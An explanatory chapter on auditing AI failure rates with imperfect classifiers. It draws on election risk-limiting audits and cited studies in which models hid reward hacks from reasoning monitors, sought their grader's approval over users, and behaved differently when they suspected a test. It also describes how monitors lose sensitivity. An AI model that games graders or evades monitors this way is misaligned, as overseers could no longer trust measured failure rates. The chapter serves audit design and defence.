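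A developer who reran the classifier on a stored collection of old failures would measure 90% again, because the collection still has the old mix of failures. Planted failures written before the training run have the same problem. Only failures from the current system have the new mix, and the auditor can get an unbiased sample of them only by checking unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones.

### Evidence from real training runs

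The fall from 90% to 30% is invented, but there is some evidence that training shifts a monitor's error rates in this direction. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest *reward hacking* (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common.

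The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that could catch only mentioned hacks would therefore have had a sensitivity of at most 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. An auditor who counted hacking words would have reported a large improvement while hacking apparently became more common.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the frequency of hacking words stayed about the same throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this was a small run that didn't feed into any production model, so it's better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a full-scale system.

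Rewarding a shortcut can also produce behaviour that a monitor of the model's reasoning would miss. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short* describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models chose them more than 99% of the time but admitted why in less than 2% of cases, so a monitor that looked for admissions would have missed nearly all of these cases. Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in a separate test without such rewards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

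Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a possible cause in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model may learn to seek the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of doing what its developers want. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, with one copy's documents contradicting the other's about what the grader rewards, and compared how the copies behaved.

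They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
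|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

This experiment didn't measure any classifier's sensitivity, and the models' beliefs about the grader were artificial. The experiment still matters for audits because a model that follows its grader will also follow the grader's mistakes. If the grader resembles the audit classifier, the model will tend to stop committing the failures the classifier catches and may keep committing the ones it misses, which changes the mix of failures as in the previous example.

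### Ranking systems by their flag rates

Auditors sometimes want to know only which of two systems is safer. If the classifier is better than guessing and has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both systems, the system with the higher flag rate has the higher failure rate.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* that a judge's scores alone can't reliably identify the best system when the judge's bias can differ between systems in unknown ways. For any method that uses only those scores, they construct two situations that produce exactly the same data but have different best systems. In at least one of them, the method picks the wrong system at least half the time.

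In the running example, the classifier flags 9.25% of system A's outputs and 7.5% of system B's, and the auditor knows that A fails 5% of the time. If the classifier catches 90% of B's failures, B fails 2.9% of the time and is safer than A. If it catches only 30%, B fails 10% of the time and A is safer. B's flag rate is 7.5% in both cases, so collecting more classifier labels can't show which is true.

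Gaming makes this a practical problem, because developers rarely train two systems against the same classifier to the same degree. A system never trained against the classifier may look worse than a gamed system with twice as many failures. The same applies to two versions of one system, such as those before and after training described above.

Ao and colleagues solve this by having humans check some of the judged outputs, using active sampling and inverse-probability weighting. The checks go mainly to outputs where the judge is least reliable and to systems that are hardest to tell apart. The auditor stops when one system's confidence interval lies entirely above the others'.

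In simulations, the intervals contained the true values more than 98% of the time, and the method saved 70 to 90% of the cost overall. However, one of the main simulations was an easy case. The judge was biased by the same amount on all four systems, whose true scores ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, so its scores alone would have ranked them correctly. The proof also covers judges whose bias varies, but the savings from that simulation may not carry over to gamed classifiers.

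### Fixing the outputs and drawing the sample

New random checks protect the result only if the sample really is random and the outputs in it are the ones the system produced. When someone has an interest in the outcome, the auditor has to take steps to ensure both.

The developer should commit to the list of outputs and the classifier's labels before anyone knows which outputs the experts will check. If the sample were drawn first, someone could correct or remove the selected outputs and leave the rest alone. For a system that fails 10% of the time, replacing half of the failures in the sample with good outputs would lower the estimate to 5%, and the usual confidence interval would not reveal the tampering. A simple way to commit to the list is to publish a *cryptographic hash* of it, a short string computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone changed a single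 item.

A hash lets the auditor check that the list hasn't changed, but not that it is complete. The auditor also needs an independent count of the outputs, for example from billing records or server logs, to compare with the length of the list.

The draw must also be unpredictable. If the experts always check the first 400 outputs of the month, anyone who wants a good result knows which outputs matter. After the developer has fixed the list of outputs, the auditor can draw the sample using a newly generated random number from a source that neither side controls. An unpredictable draw can't hide the audit itself, so it works best on a log of ordinary use, where any output could be in the sample.

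### Keeping the audit classifier out of training

The most direct way to protect the classifier's quality is never to train against it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a policy of this kind from Google, which avoids training directly against its monitors or using what they flag as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix training environments that a model could exploit.

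Even with such a policy, a classifier can influence training indirectly. A developer who compares several versions of a system and releases the one with the fewest flags is selecting partly for violations that the classifier misses. thezvi also suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason a model's reasoning is getting harder to monitor. Training against one language model may also teach a system to get past another that makes similar mistakes, so a separate audit classifier gives less protection if it comes from the same family as the training classifier.

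Repeated testing adds a purely statistical problem. *Ecosystem*, a textbook chapter on AI benchmarks from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that developers can overfit a hidden test set without seeing it, because each score reveals a little about its contents. Luck alone can substantially lower the estimated failure rate. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the running example's system, all failing 5% of the time, and runs the classifier on 1,000 outputs from each. The lowest of the 20 flag rates would be about 7.5% on average, as low as in the gamed system, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would convert it to an estimated failure rate of about 3%.

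Running the final audit on new outputs removes this luck. It doesn't help if the selected version's failures really are harder to detect, so the auditor also needs new gold-standard checks. The Stanford chapter recommends adding noise to hidden test scores or controlling their release, so that repeated submissions reveal less. Similarly, the auditor can give developers a pass or fail instead of the list of flagged outputs, though they then learn less about what to repair.

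### Measuring the error rates again

Error rates depend on the system, the classifier and the evidence it sees, so a change in any of them can make the old figures wrong. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored runs by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning.

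OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of runs or explain the decline, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the figures are right, an auditor who measured the monitor's sensitivity without the reasoning and then used the monitor with the reasoning would assume a sensitivity of 81% when it was 49%. Even without false alarms, the corrected failure rate would be only 60% of the true rate.

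Newer systems may also be harder to monitor than the ones auditors measured their classifiers on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This is a reason to expect old sensitivity figures to be too high.

An auditor who can't afford a full audit of every version can still test whether the old error rates hold. In the running example, 60 random checks of unflagged outputs cost $1,200. The chance of finding two or more failures is about 4% if the old rates hold and about 95% after the gaming described above. The auditor could therefore stop using the old correction and run a new audit if the checks find two or more failures.

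This quick test often misses smaller changes. If the failure rate stayed at 5% but sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the 60 checks would find two or more failures only 37% of the time. A clean result therefore does not justify using the old rates when the decision is close. For a system that fails 1 time in 1,000, 60 checks would reveal almost nothing.

### A minimum chance of being checked

Unequal checking rates save a lot of money when the classifier is good, but they can also cause the audit to miss failures. If the auditor never checks outputs with very low risk scores, failures among those outputs can't affect the estimate. Ao and colleagues' method therefore requires every output to have a fixed minimum chance of being checked, whatever its score.

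Suppose 100 failures have scores so low that only this minimum applies to them. With a 1% minimum, the chance that the experts miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With a 3% minimum it is 5%. The cost depends on how many outputs share the low scores:

| Minimum chance of a check | Chance of missing all 100 failures | Cost for 10,000 low-score outputs | Cost for 1,000,000 low-score outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
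| 1% | 37% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 3% | 5% | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| 5% | 0.6% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden failure requires a minimum sampling probability of about 3 divided by the number of hidden failures. When those failures are rare among the low-score outputs, a minimum that high means reviewing about as many outputs as a direct search would.

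Finding one hidden failure is also much easier than measuring how many there are. With a 3% minimum, each failure the experts find counts as about 33 in the estimate. They would find three of the 100 on average, but they could easily find one or five, which would make the estimate 33 or 167. The auditor would know that something was wrong but would need to check more low-score outputs to estimate the number of failures reliably.

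A low minimum also widens confidence intervals that stay valid if the auditor stops early. In Ao and colleagues' formula, one term of the margin of error is inversely proportional to the minimum. For a single system at 95% confidence, that term alone stays above one percentage point until the classifier has labelled about 48,000 outputs with a 1% minimum, or 16,000 with a 3% minimum. Either way, the auditor would make at least 480 checks, more than the direct audit in the running example needs for a one-point standard error.

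### How election audits use machines they don't trust

Election officials face a similar problem. Scanners count paper ballots quickly, but a scanner may be faulty or someone may have tampered with it. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people inspect randomly chosen paper ballots to cap the chance of confirming a wrong outcome, typically at 5 or 10%. If the evidence isn't strong enough, they inspect more, up to a full hand count.

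In a *ballot-polling audit*, people check the paper ballots without using the scanner's reading of each one. In a *ballot-comparison audit*, officials first commit to the scanner's reading of every ballot, and people then compare a random sample of those readings with the paper.

Ballot polling works like the betting tests in the section on certificates. If the scanners show that a candidate won by 55% to 45%, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.9 for each one for the loser, and confirms the result if the total reaches $20.

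Ballot comparison relies instead on the fact that one misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. If the reported margin is 10% of all ballots and the reported winner didn't really win, the scanners must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. If 59 randomly chosen ballots all match their readings, an auditor can rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

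The standard formulas for a large two-candidate election with a 5% risk limit give these sample sizes:

| Reported result | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, if every reading matches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 153 | 29 |
| 55% to 45% | 608 | 59 |
| 51% to 49% | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | about 60,000 | 598 |

The averages for ballot polling assume that the reported shares are correct. Practical comparison audits start with slightly larger samples, so that an occasional misreading doesn't force them to expand.

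When the margin halves, ballot polling needs about four times as many ballots, while ballot comparison needs only twice as many. In close elections, the untrusted scanner therefore saves nearly all of the work. The guarantee does not depend on the scanner being accurate. A faulty or manipulated scanner produces mismatches, so the auditor has to inspect more paper.

Election officials also follow the precautions described above. In Colorado, which has run these audits statewide since 2017, counties submit their scanner readings and a list of where every ballot is stored. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the random number that determines the sample. The list serves as the independent count, since a paper ballot with no scanner reading counts against the reported result.

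AI auditors can copy these procedures, but they shouldn't expect the same reduction in sample size. A good scanner's reading almost always matches the paper ballot, but the classifier in the running example misclassifies 5.25% of outputs even before gaming, so 288 comparisons would contain about 15 mismatches. Election officials can also fall back on a full hand count. Nobody can check every output of an AI system in constant use, so the nearest equivalent is to refuse the certificate.

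### Systems that behave differently under audit

All of these precautions protect inferences from the sample to the population it was drawn from. They can't help if the system behaves differently in that population than in the outputs the auditor cares about. If a system fails 1% of the time in tests and 5% of the time in use, even a perfect audit of the tests will report 1%.

Models often notice tests. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5% of the analysed sessions from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

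A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 70% of test cases and 14% of real cases, it will fail 2.2% of the time in testing and 4.4% of the time in use. The test would show half the true failure rate, and gold-standard checks on the test outputs would not reveal the difference, however many were run.

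A model can also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. This version refused harmful requests unrelated to grading as reliably as the ordinary model did, but it complied with some of them when the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. An audit that looked like a graded task would have overstated how often this model misbehaves in ordinary use, so an auditor can't simply assume that tests understate misbehaviour and adjust the measured rate upward.

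Sampling from logs of ordinary use avoids most of this problem, because the system produced those outputs before anyone selected them for an audit. If the system sometimes responds to a real conversation as if it were a test, those responses are part of its normal behaviour and should be included when measuring the failure rate. But no such logs exist before release, when a certificate would be most useful.

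Højmark and colleagues' method can show how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, so an auditor can at least use it to judge whether gaming is a concern. The method requires access to train the model and doesn't produce a corrected failure rate. Højmark and colleagues also found examples of models that recognised the experiment itself as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

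### Failures that also fool the experts

Random checks can correct for the classifier's mistakes only if the experts notice them. Training that favours failures the classifier misses may also favour failures that people miss, since both can miss a confident and plausible wrong answer. Suppose half of the 7,000 missed failures in the gamed example also look fine to the experts. The failure rate estimated from new random checks would then average 6.5% instead of 10%, and the classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 46% instead of 30%.

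Reviewers who share the classifier's blind spots won't catch the gaming, so the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a log of what an agent actually did or a test of whether its code works. Election audits have the same weakness. If a touch-screen machine prints the wrong name on a paper ballot and the voter doesn't notice, the scanner will read the ballot correctly and the audit will find no mismatch between the ballot and the scan.
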